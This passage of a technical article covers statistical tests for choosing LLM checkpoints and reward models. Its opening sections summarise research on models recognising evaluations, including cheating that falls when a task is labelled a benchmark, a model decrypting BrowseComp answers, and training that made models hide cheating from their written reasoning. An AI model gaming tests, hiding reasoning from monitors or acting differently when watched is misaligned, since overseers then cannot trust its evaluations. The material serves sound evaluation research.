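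### Why a model's effect can change between stages

A checkpoint's measured advantage can shrink on held-out data while its true advantage stays the same. But the true advantage can also change if the held-out evaluation uses a different grader or different prompts. If the selection grader overrates long answers and the held-out grader doesn't, a checkpoint loses whatever part of its lead came from writing longer answers. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists unrepresentative prompts as one reason evaluation results may not track behaviour in deployment, and proposes building tests from de-identified conversations with a recently deployed model.

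The selection and held-out evaluations can differ and still have a common effect, as long as the differences change the candidate's and the incumbent's scores equally. For example, if the held-out questions are harder and lower every model's accuracy by 10 points, the candidate's advantage over the incumbent stays the same.

Models that recognize tests can produce such a difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each closed-source family the newest model did best. The same paper cites Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early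 in training and 80% later. A late checkpoint may therefore recognize an evaluation that an early one doesn't.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it studied distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

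*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares six models in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. The evaluations were long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's objective changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the objective they were given was correct. The gap between evaluation and production was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect objective. A selection score can therefore understate real performance as well as overstate it, and the size of the error can differ between models.

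A newer model may respond to the word "benchmark" itself. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With it, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.1 were the incumbent and Fable 5.2 the candidate, the improvement would be 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. The newer model cheats less in both cases, but the two figures measure different effects, so pooling them would give an average that describes neither situation. The experiment covers one artificial task, and neither version is real use.

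Developers' own reports may not settle how much to correct for evaluation awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal states concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The comparable figures for three earlier models were 32–36%. According to cheema, the card gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without knowing the direction of the effect, nobody can say whether pooling would favour the new model or the earlier ones.

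Test recognition can also change what a capability score means. BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests whether models can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is evidence of some ability, but not of the search skill the score is supposed to measure. An incumbent that couldn't decrypt the answers would look worse at searching than it is.

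Training can also break the link between a measure and the behaviour if it acts on the measure directly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

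Suppose a developer had compared the last checkpoint of that run with the first by counting such terms in stage 1 and inspecting the solutions in stage 2. Stage 1 would show a large improvement and stage 2 a deterioration. With enough transcripts in stage 1, a combination test could still reject the null hypothesis, and the developer would conclude that the model cheats less. Using the word count in both stages would make their results agree, but the count no longer tracks cheating.

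## Running the test on training checkpoints

A developer who draws the selection items and the fresh items from one pool can run the combination test on checkpoints, often within hours.

### The procedure

The developer needs a fixed list of saved checkpoints and an incumbent that they named before scoring any of them.

1. Before scoring, the developer fixes the grader, prompts, sampling settings, significance level, weights, number of fresh items and method for testing joint hypotheses. They split one pool of items at random into a selection set and a fresh set, keeping related items together.
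2. They score the incumbent and every checkpoint on the selection set. For each checkpoint they count *repairs*, the items it gets right and the incumbent gets wrong, and *breakages*, the reverse. These counts give each checkpoint a stage 1 p-value.
3. They choose a checkpoint, for any reason that doesn't involve the fresh items.
4. They score the chosen checkpoint and the incumbent on the fresh items and count repairs and breakages again.
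5. They combine the two stages for every hypothesis that includes the chosen checkpoint, and declare an improvement only if every combined p-value is at most 0.025.

With four checkpoints, step 5 involves eight hypotheses. If the chosen checkpoint has the smallest stage 1 p-value, the Bonferroni method lets the developer check only the joint hypothesis that none of the four is better, because its corrected p-value, four times the chosen checkpoint's own, is the largest of the eight. Otherwise, the developer has to check all eight. Bonferroni is valid however strongly the checkpoints' scores are correlated.

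The list has to include every checkpoint the developer might have kept after seeing its score. *PragReST* saved a checkpoint at every step of its reinforcement learning and considered all of them, which would make the correction severe. A developer who plans to run the test could list only every tenth checkpoint. *PragReST*'s other rules are a better model. Its selection set came from a sample of 100 questions in each of six categories, each checkpoint answered each question once with no random sampling, and exact ties went to the later checkpoint.

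### Counting disagreements

Let $b$ be the number of repairs, $c$ the number of breakages and $n$ the number of items. The checkpoint's measured gain is $\hat\delta = (b-c)/n$, and its normal score is

$$z = \frac{\hat\delta}{\sqrt{\left[(b+c)/n - \hat\delta^2\right]/n}}.$$

Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the gain. McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947, for comparing two percentages measured on the same subjects. It also has an exact form. If the two models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to be a repair as a breakage, so the number of repairs behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ fair coin tosses. The one-sided p-value is the probability of at least $b$ heads:

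$$p = 2^{-(b+c)}\sum_{r=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{r}.$$

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the exact test in the other direction, to check whether a compressed model has become less accurate than the original. They calculate that if both models get about half the items right and disagree on 10% of them, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. One of their compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B lost 0.79 points over about 25,000 items. The standard error of that loss is 0.19 points with pairing, but would be about 0.44 without it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general, because it adds power without requiring more data.

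Some disagreements are unrelated to training. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, 1.3% of the item scores changed, and moving it to different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. They attribute this to rounding errors. Such changes should favour neither model on average, but they add noise. A developer can limit them by running both models on the same setup.

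Related items are a more serious problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) both give standard errors that account for correlation between a model's results on grouped items, such as several questions about one passage. In the extreme case, 1,600 items might be 800 questions in two wordings each, with every model scoring the same on both wordings. A normal score of 1.90, calculated as if all the items were independent, should then be 1.34.

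The exact test doesn't solve this. Chen and Li give an artificial example with five items that always change together. An update repairs all five with probability 1/10 and otherwise breaks all five. The update is harmful on average, but the test accepts it 10% of the time at a nominal 5% level, because five repairs out of five give a p-value of 0.031.

### A worked example

A developer has four checkpoints, 400 selection items and 1,600 fresh items. They choose the checkpoint with the best score on the selection set. This checkpoint disagrees with the incumbent on 10% of the items in each set. Each squared weight equals that set's share of the 2,000 items, so the weights are $\sqrt{0.2}$ and $\sqrt{0.8}$.

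| | Selection set | Fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 400 | 1,600 |
| Repairs and breakages | 26 and 14 | 92 and 68 |
| Gain | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Standard error | 1.57 points | 0.79 points |
| Normal score | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| p-value for all four checkpoints (Bonferroni) | 0.113 | – |
| Score used in the combination | 1.21 | 1.90 |

The combined score is $\sqrt{0.2} \times 1.21 + \sqrt{0.8} \times 1.90 = 2.24$, which gives a p-value of 0.013, so the developer can declare an improvement.

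The fresh items alone would give a p-value of 0.029, which misses the 0.025 level. Pooling all 2,000 items without a correction would give about 0.005, which is too small. If all four checkpoints were exactly as good as the incumbent and their leads had a correlation of 0.5, uncorrected pooling would produce a false positive about 4.7% of the time.

The gain fell by half between the stages, but this isn't evidence that the stages measure different effects. The standard error of the difference between the two gains is about 1.8 points, even before allowing for the upward bias in the first gain from selecting the best-scoring checkpoint.

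The table below changes one part of the analysis at a time.

| Analysis | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.013 |
| Dunnett's method instead of Bonferroni, correlation 0.5 | 0.011 |
| Exact test in both stages | 0.019 |
| Ten checkpoints instead of four | 0.0253 |
| Pairing ignored, models about 50% accurate | 0.35 |

Ignoring the pairing does far more damage than any choice of correction. The result is also less secure than 0.013 suggests, since the same scores would have failed the test if the developer had considered ten checkpoints. The exact test is somewhat conservative and gives a larger p-value because repairs come in whole numbers.

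### What the fresh items have to show

After choosing a checkpoint, the developer can calculate the fresh score needed to pass the test. In the example, it is $(1.96 - \sqrt{0.2} \times 1.21)/\sqrt{0.8} = 1.59$, which corresponds to a gain of about 1.25 points. Without the selection data, the gain would have to be about 1.55 points.

Pooling can also make success harder. If the best of the four checkpoints leads by less than about 2.2 points on the 400 selection items, its corrected stage 1 score is so low that it has to do better on the fresh items than it would have to without pooling. The developer can't drop the selection data at that point, so they have to decide before scoring anything whether to pool. Pooling is less attractive when they expect small differences among many checkpoints.

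*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends calculating in advance the smallest difference an evaluation can reliably detect. A paired test at the 2.5% level needs roughly $7.85\,d/\delta^2$ fresh items for 80% power, where $d$ is the share of items on which the models disagree and $\delta$ is the true gain. With 10% disagreement and a true gain of 1.5 points, the test needs about 3,500 items if the fresh set is the only evidence. With 1,600 items, the power is a little under 50%. More disagreement makes a given gain harder to detect because the extra repairs and breakages mostly cancel out.

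Kübler and colleagues suggest removing items whose scores are unlikely to change. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times with some randomness on 12,032 questions, and the scores on 5,604 of them never changed. Leaving out such questions nearly halved the testing needed for two compressed versions of the model and lost 11–14% of the disagreements. The method probably suits compression better than further training, because a checkpoint that has learned something new may correctly answer exactly the items that the incumbent always got wrong. A developer who trims the pool should do so before splitting it, using only the incumbent's answers, and should then limit the claim to the kind of items that remain.

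### Which side was lucky

Selection luck inflates the measured gain when the new checkpoint won on the selection items, and shrinks it when the incumbent did. Experiments have found both effects, at similar sizes. In Chang and colleagues' split-half comparison, luck added 1.29 points to the chosen checkpoint's lead. Chen and Li compared updated models with incumbents that had won on the reused items. The update's gain measured on those items was too low by an average of 1.07 to 1.75 points across their main groups of experiments.

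A developer may also choose both models on the same items, for instance by keeping last month's winner as the incumbent and picking this month's challenger on the same selection set. The two kinds of luck then partly cancel, but nobody can assume that they cancel exactly. Using new selection items avoids the problem. (What happens when a developer reuses one set over many rounds is a separate question.)

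*Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026), which concerns models that infer emotions from brain recordings, measures this kind of luck by exchanging two pools of data. It picks the most accurate checkpoint on each pool, then scores both checkpoints on both pools. Their average accuracy on the pools they were picked on can never be lower than their average on the exchanged pools, because each pool's winner is at least as accurate on that pool as the other checkpoint is. Testing whether the gap between these averages is positive would therefore be pointless, but the size of the gap is informative.

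*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) had only 100 prompts for both choosing and evaluating checkpoints. It split them in half 200 times, each time choosing the best checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. It reported the checkpoint that won most often, and the held-out scores matched the reported scores on all 100 prompts. This is a sensible check for an inflated score, but the held-out scores can't serve as stage 2 of a combination test, because all 200 splits use the same 100 prompts and every prompt influences which checkpoint wins most often.

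### Testing an update to a chosen incumbent

Chen and Li use the incumbent's luck to derive a guarantee for a developer who trains the selected model further and tests the update on the same items. The incumbent has already answered the selection items, so comparing the two models on one of them takes one new answer, while a fresh item takes two. A budget of 256 answers therefore allows 256 comparisons on reused items or 128 on fresh ones. Any budget left after the selection items goes to fresh items, and the exact test pools all the comparisons without a correction.

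Their Theorem 3.3 proves that the false-positive rate stays at or below the nominal level, which they set at 5%, under these conditions:

- The items are independent draws from one distribution, and any fresh items come from the same distribution.
- A single rule marks every answer right or wrong, both for choosing the incumbent and for testing the update.
- The incumbent is the model with the most correct selection answers, and a rule fixed in advance breaks ties.
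- The developer fixes the update's recipe, data and random seeds for every possible winner without using the selection results.

The guarantee holds however the models' scores on an item are correlated. It also holds separately for each possible winner, so it limits both the selection-conditional error and the marginal error.

The proof conditions on how many of the two models (the incumbent and its update) got each item right. Only items that exactly one model got right matter. If the update is no better, each of these is a repair with probability at most one half before selection is taken into account. Changing one of them from a breakage to a repair takes a correct answer away from the incumbent, which makes the incumbent less likely to have won the selection. Conditioning on its win therefore makes a large number of repairs less likely, so the exact test's error rate can only fall.

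Chen and Li tested the method on 224 cohorts, each containing several fine-tuned models and an update to the winner. In the 112 newer cohorts, they compared three models on 256 items. Half of the updates used a recipe meant to improve the model, and the rest used recipes meant to harm it, either by training on only part of the task or by repeating 64 examples. The alternative was a fresh audit, which discards the selection answers and uses the same budget on new items.

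| Cohorts | Updates accepted with reuse | Updates accepted by fresh audit | Difference in final accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 earlier, word inflection, all helpful | 99 of 112 | 86 of 112 | +1.03 points (0.31 to 1.75) |
| 64 newer, word inflection | 26 of 32 helpful, 1 of 32 harmful | 28 of 32 helpful, 0 of 32 harmful | −0.22 points (−0.72 to 0.27) |
| 48 newer, bank customers' queries | 22 of 24 helpful, 0 of 24 harmful | 21 of 24 helpful, 0 of 24 harmful | +0.23 points (−0.90 to 1.36) |

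"Helpful" and "harmful" are labels for the recipes in the newer cohorts, and the one "harmful" recipe that passed had raised accuracy on separate test items by 1.86 points. The clear advantage for reuse comes from the earlier cohorts, where Chen and Li chose the final version of the fresh audit after seeing the results. The newer experiments, which they planned in advance, don't show that either method leads to more accurate models.

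This roughly matches the method's arithmetic. Reuse supplies more comparisons, but the incumbent's lucky score on the reused items shrinks the measured gain. By Chen and Li's approximation, reuse has more power only if this shrinkage is less than about 29% of the true gain. With a shrinkage of 1.07 to 1.75 points, the true gain must therefore be at least 4 to 6 points. The helpful updates in the newer cohorts gained 10 to 12 points on average, so the fresh audit already detected most of them. The incumbent's luck can still decide individual cases. One update to the bank-query model raised test accuracy by 14.7 points but accuracy on the reused items by only 4.3 points, and the reuse test rejected it.

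Reuse did save evaluations. Both methods can stop once no result on the remaining items could change the decision, and stopping then does not affect the error rate. In the bank-query cohorts, this would have saved an average of 96 of 256 answers with reuse and 48 with the fresh audit. A developer running the combination test can stop stage 2 early in the same way.

The guarantee fails if the developer uses the selection items to choose the update. Chen and Li prove this with an example that has three equally common types of item. The incumbent gets only the first type right, one possible update gets only the second, and another gets only the third, so all three models are equally accurate. On 19 items, an update chosen in advance passes the exact test 2.8% of the time. If the developer picks whichever update scores higher on those items, it passes 5.3% of the time, above the 5% limit.

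The excess is small because the exact test is conservative with so few items, but the rate has still nearly doubled. The proof also doesn't cover an incumbent chosen by another score, such as validation loss, since the model with the lowest loss may not have the most correct answers.

### Is there a gain to find?

A valid test is of little use if choosing among checkpoints rarely improves the model. Chang and colleagues found that, across 60 fine-tuning runs on mathematics, increasing the selection set from 32 examples to the full 305–313 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on separate test items by 0.32 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56).

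That improvement mostly brought the chosen checkpoint level with the last one. With 32 examples, the chosen checkpoint was on average 0.31 points less accurate than the last one, although the interval just includes zero. With the full set, its average advantage was 0.01 points (−0.33 to +0.35), as reported earlier. The average advantage was positive in 9 of the 19 configurations of model, task and training, and negative in the other 10.

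A second experiment on common-sense questions had a similar result. Chang and colleagues fixed the protocol, trained 12 new models and increased the selection set from 32 to 1,024 questions. The selected checkpoint's score improved by 0.87 points, but its final advantage over the last checkpoint was only 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.22.

These intervals show that any average benefit from choosing was small in these runs, but they don't show that choosing is useless. They do suggest that a developer should interpret a significant result carefully. If all four checkpoints in the worked example came from a successful training run, the last one might also have beaten the incumbent, and the test would have detected the benefit of training instead of the benefit of choosing. To claim a benefit from choosing, the developer has to name the last checkpoint as the incumbent.

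Such a test would need about 64,000 fresh items at 10% disagreement to detect even a true gain of 0.35 points, the top of the interval in the mathematics runs. With 1,600 items, the fresh data alone would detect that gain about 6% of the time, compared with the 2.5% expected if there were no gain. Keeping the last checkpoint may be better when the expected benefit is this small.

### What the p-value refers to

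The p-value of 0.013 in the worked example applies to particular saved models. It accounts for the chance that another draw of items from the same pool would have favoured a different checkpoint or given a different gain, but not for the chance that retraining with another random seed would have produced worse checkpoints. Differences between training runs can matter. In *PragReST*, accuracy on one benchmark had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across three training runs, almost as large as the 1.5-point gain on the fresh items.

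The width of an interval depends on what is allowed to vary, even when the estimate stays the same. For the 0.32-point benefit of more selection data, Chang and colleagues give an interval of 0.17 to 0.48 if only the test questions vary, and 0.10 to 0.56 if the configurations vary. The widths differ more for Chen and Li's 1.03-point advantage from reuse in the earlier cohorts, where the interval is 0.80 to 1.25 points for new test items with the same models and 0.31 to 1.75 for new cohorts.

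The narrower question is usually the right one for a developer who will ship the saved checkpoint, because users will get that exact copy. To claim that the training recipe works, the developer has to repeat the training and use the number of runs, not the number of items, as the sample size.

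## Choosing among reward models by a short evaluation

A short evaluation of a reward model measures how well it ranks answers, but the developer cares about the language model they will later train with it. Choosing a checkpoint is more direct, because the short evaluation scores the model that users will get. A reward model that ranks answers well may not produce a good language model, and the results can vary between training runs that use the same reward model.

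### Two correlations

Suppose a developer picks the reward model with the highest benchmark score, trains a language model with it, and tests that model. The benchmark scores and final test results can be correlated in two ways, which have different consequences.

*Shared noise* means that a reward model that is lucky on the benchmark also tends to be lucky in the final test. It inflates the false-positive rate, as the item-level correlation did for checkpoints. It is probably small for reward models, because luck on the benchmark depends on which answers the benchmark includes, while luck in the final test depends on randomness in training and on other test items. A developer who tests the chosen reward model only in new training runs and on new items therefore doesn't need to correct for having picked the top scorer.

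*Agreement across candidates* means that reward models with higher scores produce better language models. It corresponds to the correlation across trials in medicine. Agreement doesn't inflate the false-positive rate, but it determines whether the choice is better than a random one.

A test can be valid even if the selection before it was useless. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 13 different reward models. Each raised answer quality by at least 0.220 on the study's scale, and the standard deviation between repeated runs was at most 0.018. A developer who chose the worst of the 13 would easily pass a test against the original model. To find out whether a new reward model is worth adopting, the developer has to use a language model trained with the incumbent reward model as the control.

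### Ranking a fixed set of answers

The evidence for choosing a reward model by its benchmark score is strongest for best-of-N sampling. *RewardBench 2* took 16 answers to each question from one language model, on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on these tests. Best-of-N sampling is very similar to the benchmark, which mostly consists of picking the one correct answer out of four.

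The 0.87 correlation also comes from a set of reward models that includes very weak ones. A developer usually chooses among a few good models whose scores are closer together, which lowers the correlation. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, the correlation falls to about 0.66 for a shortlist with half the spread in benchmark scores, and to about 0.40 for one with a quarter of the spread.

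### Training a model with the rewards

Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers unlike any in the benchmark. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training can keep pushing the language model towards it, so the reward rises while quality falls. Measurements of this effect, called over-optimization, go back to *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023).

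*RewardBench 2* also trained a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave worse results, but between 49.8 and 68.5 a higher score brought no clear benefit. The reward models in that range all raised the average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparison model trained directly on preference data.

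Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model started from different models. Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly helped because they started from Llama Instruct instead of a Tulu model, although both families derive from the same Llama 3.1 base. Results also suffered when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. The gap remained when these mismatched reward models were tried in a second setting with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original language model.

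The paper reports the best intermediate checkpoint over a variety of training settings, so these results are themselves selected. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With 30 checkpoints, it will be about 2.0 points too high. The untrained model's score of 54.1 is not inflated this way, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training. A run that peaks and then collapses can also get the same score as one that keeps improving, which may make the reward models look more alike than they are.

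Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, likewise report the best checkpoint before collapse when they compare training techniques. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, changes to the training recipe extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps and raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, from 46.6 to 50.8. A 72-billion-parameter reward model didn't need these changes, so a comparison of the two could come out differently under another recipe. Wang and colleagues also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not always lead to a higher one on ArenaHard, and suggest that RewardBench scores above 90 leave little room for improvement.

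### Similar scores, different results

The plateau in *RewardBench 2* is not a general feature of reinforcement learning. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from the same language model and also used 17 reward models, but measured how well the trained models handled questions about different cultures. In their own benchmark, CARB, a reward model chooses the most culturally appropriate of four answers, with questions covering ten cultures. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variance in results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench into other languages, explained less than 10%.

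Agreement therefore depends on both the benchmark and the outcome. A developer can't assume that a correlation reported for general ability will hold for, say, customer support in Thai.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found two reward models with nearly the same scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Both write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
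| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Effect on the trained language model | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so the collapse could not be predicted from it. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference between the runs to the reasons behind the reward models' verdicts. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic answer, but only because the answer contains a bulleted list, and training would then teach the language model to write lists.

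They propose counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons are also sound. Across the reward models they tested, this measure correlated with the final results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. But much of the difference comes from RRM-32B, the model that prompted them to devise the measure. Recalculating the correlations from their results for the other six reward models gives 0.81 to 0.92 for the new measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. The new measure still does better, but six reward models are too few to tell by how much.

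### Thirteen reward models and four language models

Shang and colleagues ran the most thorough of these comparisons. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, for 156 runs in total. To measure quality precisely, they treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. The patterns were similar when they used a different reward model as the truth and when they used GPT models as judges.

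They also measured regret, here as a percentage of the best available improvement:

$$\text{regret} = 100 \times \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}}.$$

$R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest improvement from any of the reward models, and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the improvement from the most accurate one, which we assume the developer chooses. A regret of 0 means the developer chose the best reward model, and a regret above 100 means the chosen reward model made the language model worse.

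The table shows six of the 13 reward models used to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ordered by improvement.

| Reward model | Improvement (mean ± SD of three runs) | Accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.374 ± 0.011 | 85.0% | 69.8% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.329 ± 0.013 | 77.8% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.278 ± 0.007 | 86.4% | 70.4% |
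| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.268 ± 0.005 | 81.0% | 73.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.238 ± 0.010 | 79.6% | 72.0% |
| internlm2-1.8b | 0.220 ± 0.018 | 82.8% | 46.7% |

OffsetBias was the most accurate of the 13 reward models on the training prompts. Choosing it gives an improvement of 0.278 and a regret of 26. The average improvement over all 13 was 0.281, so a developer who picked one at random would have done just as well on average. Choosing by accuracy on the RewardBench 2 prompts would have given 0.268, slightly worse than random.

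Using either measure only to discard the weakest candidates would also have been unsafe. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy on both sets of prompts but produced the second-largest improvement. Across all 13 candidates, the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement works out to about 0.14 on the training prompts and −0.24 on the RewardBench 2 prompts.

These figures are uncertain. Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 training prompts, and OffsetBias beat GRM by seven prompts. With another 500 prompts, GRM could have come first, which would have made the regret zero. A correlation of 0.4 measured on 13 reward models has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. The evidence for weak agreement comes more from low correlations recurring across language models and settings than from any single correlation.

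### Why a mistake can speed up training

Ranking accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Shang and colleagues prove that in reinforcement learning some mistakes do little harm and others help. Their proof covers a simplified model with a fixed list of possible answers. In the simplest case, each answer has a score, called its logit, that determines its probability, and training changes that score at a rate of

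$$\pi(y)\,[r(y) - V],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the current average reward. An answer gains ground only if its reward is above average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

One of their examples has an excellent answer with reward 1 and probability 0.05, a mediocre answer with reward 0.8 and probability 0.5, and bad answers with reward −1 and total probability 0.45. The average reward is 0. The excellent answer's score rises at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, and the mediocre answer's at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, eight times as fast. The language model comes to favor the mediocre answer and may keep giving it for a very long time.

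Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1. The model being trained then moves straight towards the excellent answer, so the error makes training faster. A benchmark would still count the low reward as a mistake whenever it compared the mediocre answer with a bad one that scored as high or higher.

This suggests a modified accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the language model's current average reward, since training won't favour them anyway. The developer has to sample answers from the language model to estimate that average. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, the modified accuracy usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its rank correlation with improvement works out at about 0.29, and it picks GRM, the best reward model, so its regret is zero. But GRM led OffsetBias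 on this measure by only two prompts out of 500.

### What a weak correlation is worth

Suppose the benchmark scores and the true improvements are both normally distributed across candidates, with correlation $\rho$. The top scorer among $K$ candidates then has an expected improvement of

$$\rho\,\kappa_K$$

standard deviations above average, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum from the earlier calculation of the winner's luck. With 13 candidates, $\kappa_K$ is 1.67. A perfect benchmark would therefore find a reward model 1.67 standard deviations above average, while one with a correlation of 0.4 finds one only 0.67 above. There is also about a one in four chance that the top scorer is worse than average.

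Adding candidates improves the selected reward model only slowly. At a correlation of 0.4, a developer would need about 100 candidates to reach 1.0 standard deviations above average. If the correlation were raised to 0.6, the original 13 would be enough. Developers should therefore probably spend their time on a benchmark that resembles the intended use rather than on collecting more reward models.

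A weak benchmark is more useful for making a shortlist than for picking a single winner. If the developer kept the four top scorers, trained a language model with each, and measured the results without error, the best of the four would be about 1.4 standard deviations above average. The best of four reward models picked at random would be about 1.0 above. Most of the gain over taking the top scorer comes from the training runs, which measure the outcome directly.

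### The training run as the unit of replication

A claim that one reward model is better for training than another is about a training recipe, so the sample size is again the number of training runs.

Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as in *PragReST*. A developer trains two language models, one with each of two reward models, and compares them on 1,600 items. If their results differ on 10% of the items, item sampling contributes a standard error of about 0.8 points to the difference in scores and variation between runs contributes 1.8, for a total of about 2.0. Using ten times as many items reduces the total only to 1.9, whereas four runs per reward model on the original items reduce it to about 1.2.

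In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a rank correlation of 0.37 between reward models' accuracy on their benchmark and the results of reinforcement learning. They call the rankings statistically robust because they measured each accuracy on 767 to 1,074 pairs of answers, which gives intervals of about ±3 points. Those intervals apply only to the accuracies. The correlation is based on six reward models, and a random ordering of six would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

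Ma and colleagues' training results also vary greatly. The untrained language model scored between 0.12 and 0.15 in three subject areas. After training with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it scored 0.04, 0.36 and 0.02. They give a single score for each reward model and subject area, so a reader can't tell whether another run would have produced similar scores.

In one experiment, Shang and colleagues rewarded a language model only when its answer met two requirements at once, which it rarely did at first. Across identical training runs, the model learned to meet both requirements about half the time and otherwise learned neither. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, didn't make the outcomes consistent because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly reproducible. Two identical runs would therefore give opposite results about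 half the time.

The number of runs needed depends on the difference the developer wants to detect. For 80% power at the one-sided 2.5% level, each reward model needs roughly $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the true difference. With $\sigma = 1.3$ points, detecting a difference of 1.5 points takes about 12 runs per reward model. In Shang and colleagues' runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, $\sigma$ was typically about 0.010. Three runs each were plenty to separate GRM from OffsetBias. But nine of the 13 reward models lay between 0.268 and 0.290, and detecting a difference of 0.010 between two of these would take about 16 runs each.

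### A two-stage design with repeated training

Pilot training runs are a better basis for choosing a reward model than a benchmark score, but they can reintroduce selection bias. If the developer chooses a model because its pilot runs went well and then counts those runs in the final analysis, the noise shared by the choice and the analysis is no longer small. The combination test can correct for this, with training runs taking the place of patients in a clinical trial.

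1. The developer uses a benchmark to shortlist four reward models, preferably with prompts like those planned for training. These scores do not enter the test, because they measure ranking and not the trained model's behaviour.
2. They fix the training recipe, the outcome, the test items, the weights and the number of runs. They also fix which checkpoint counts, such as the last one.
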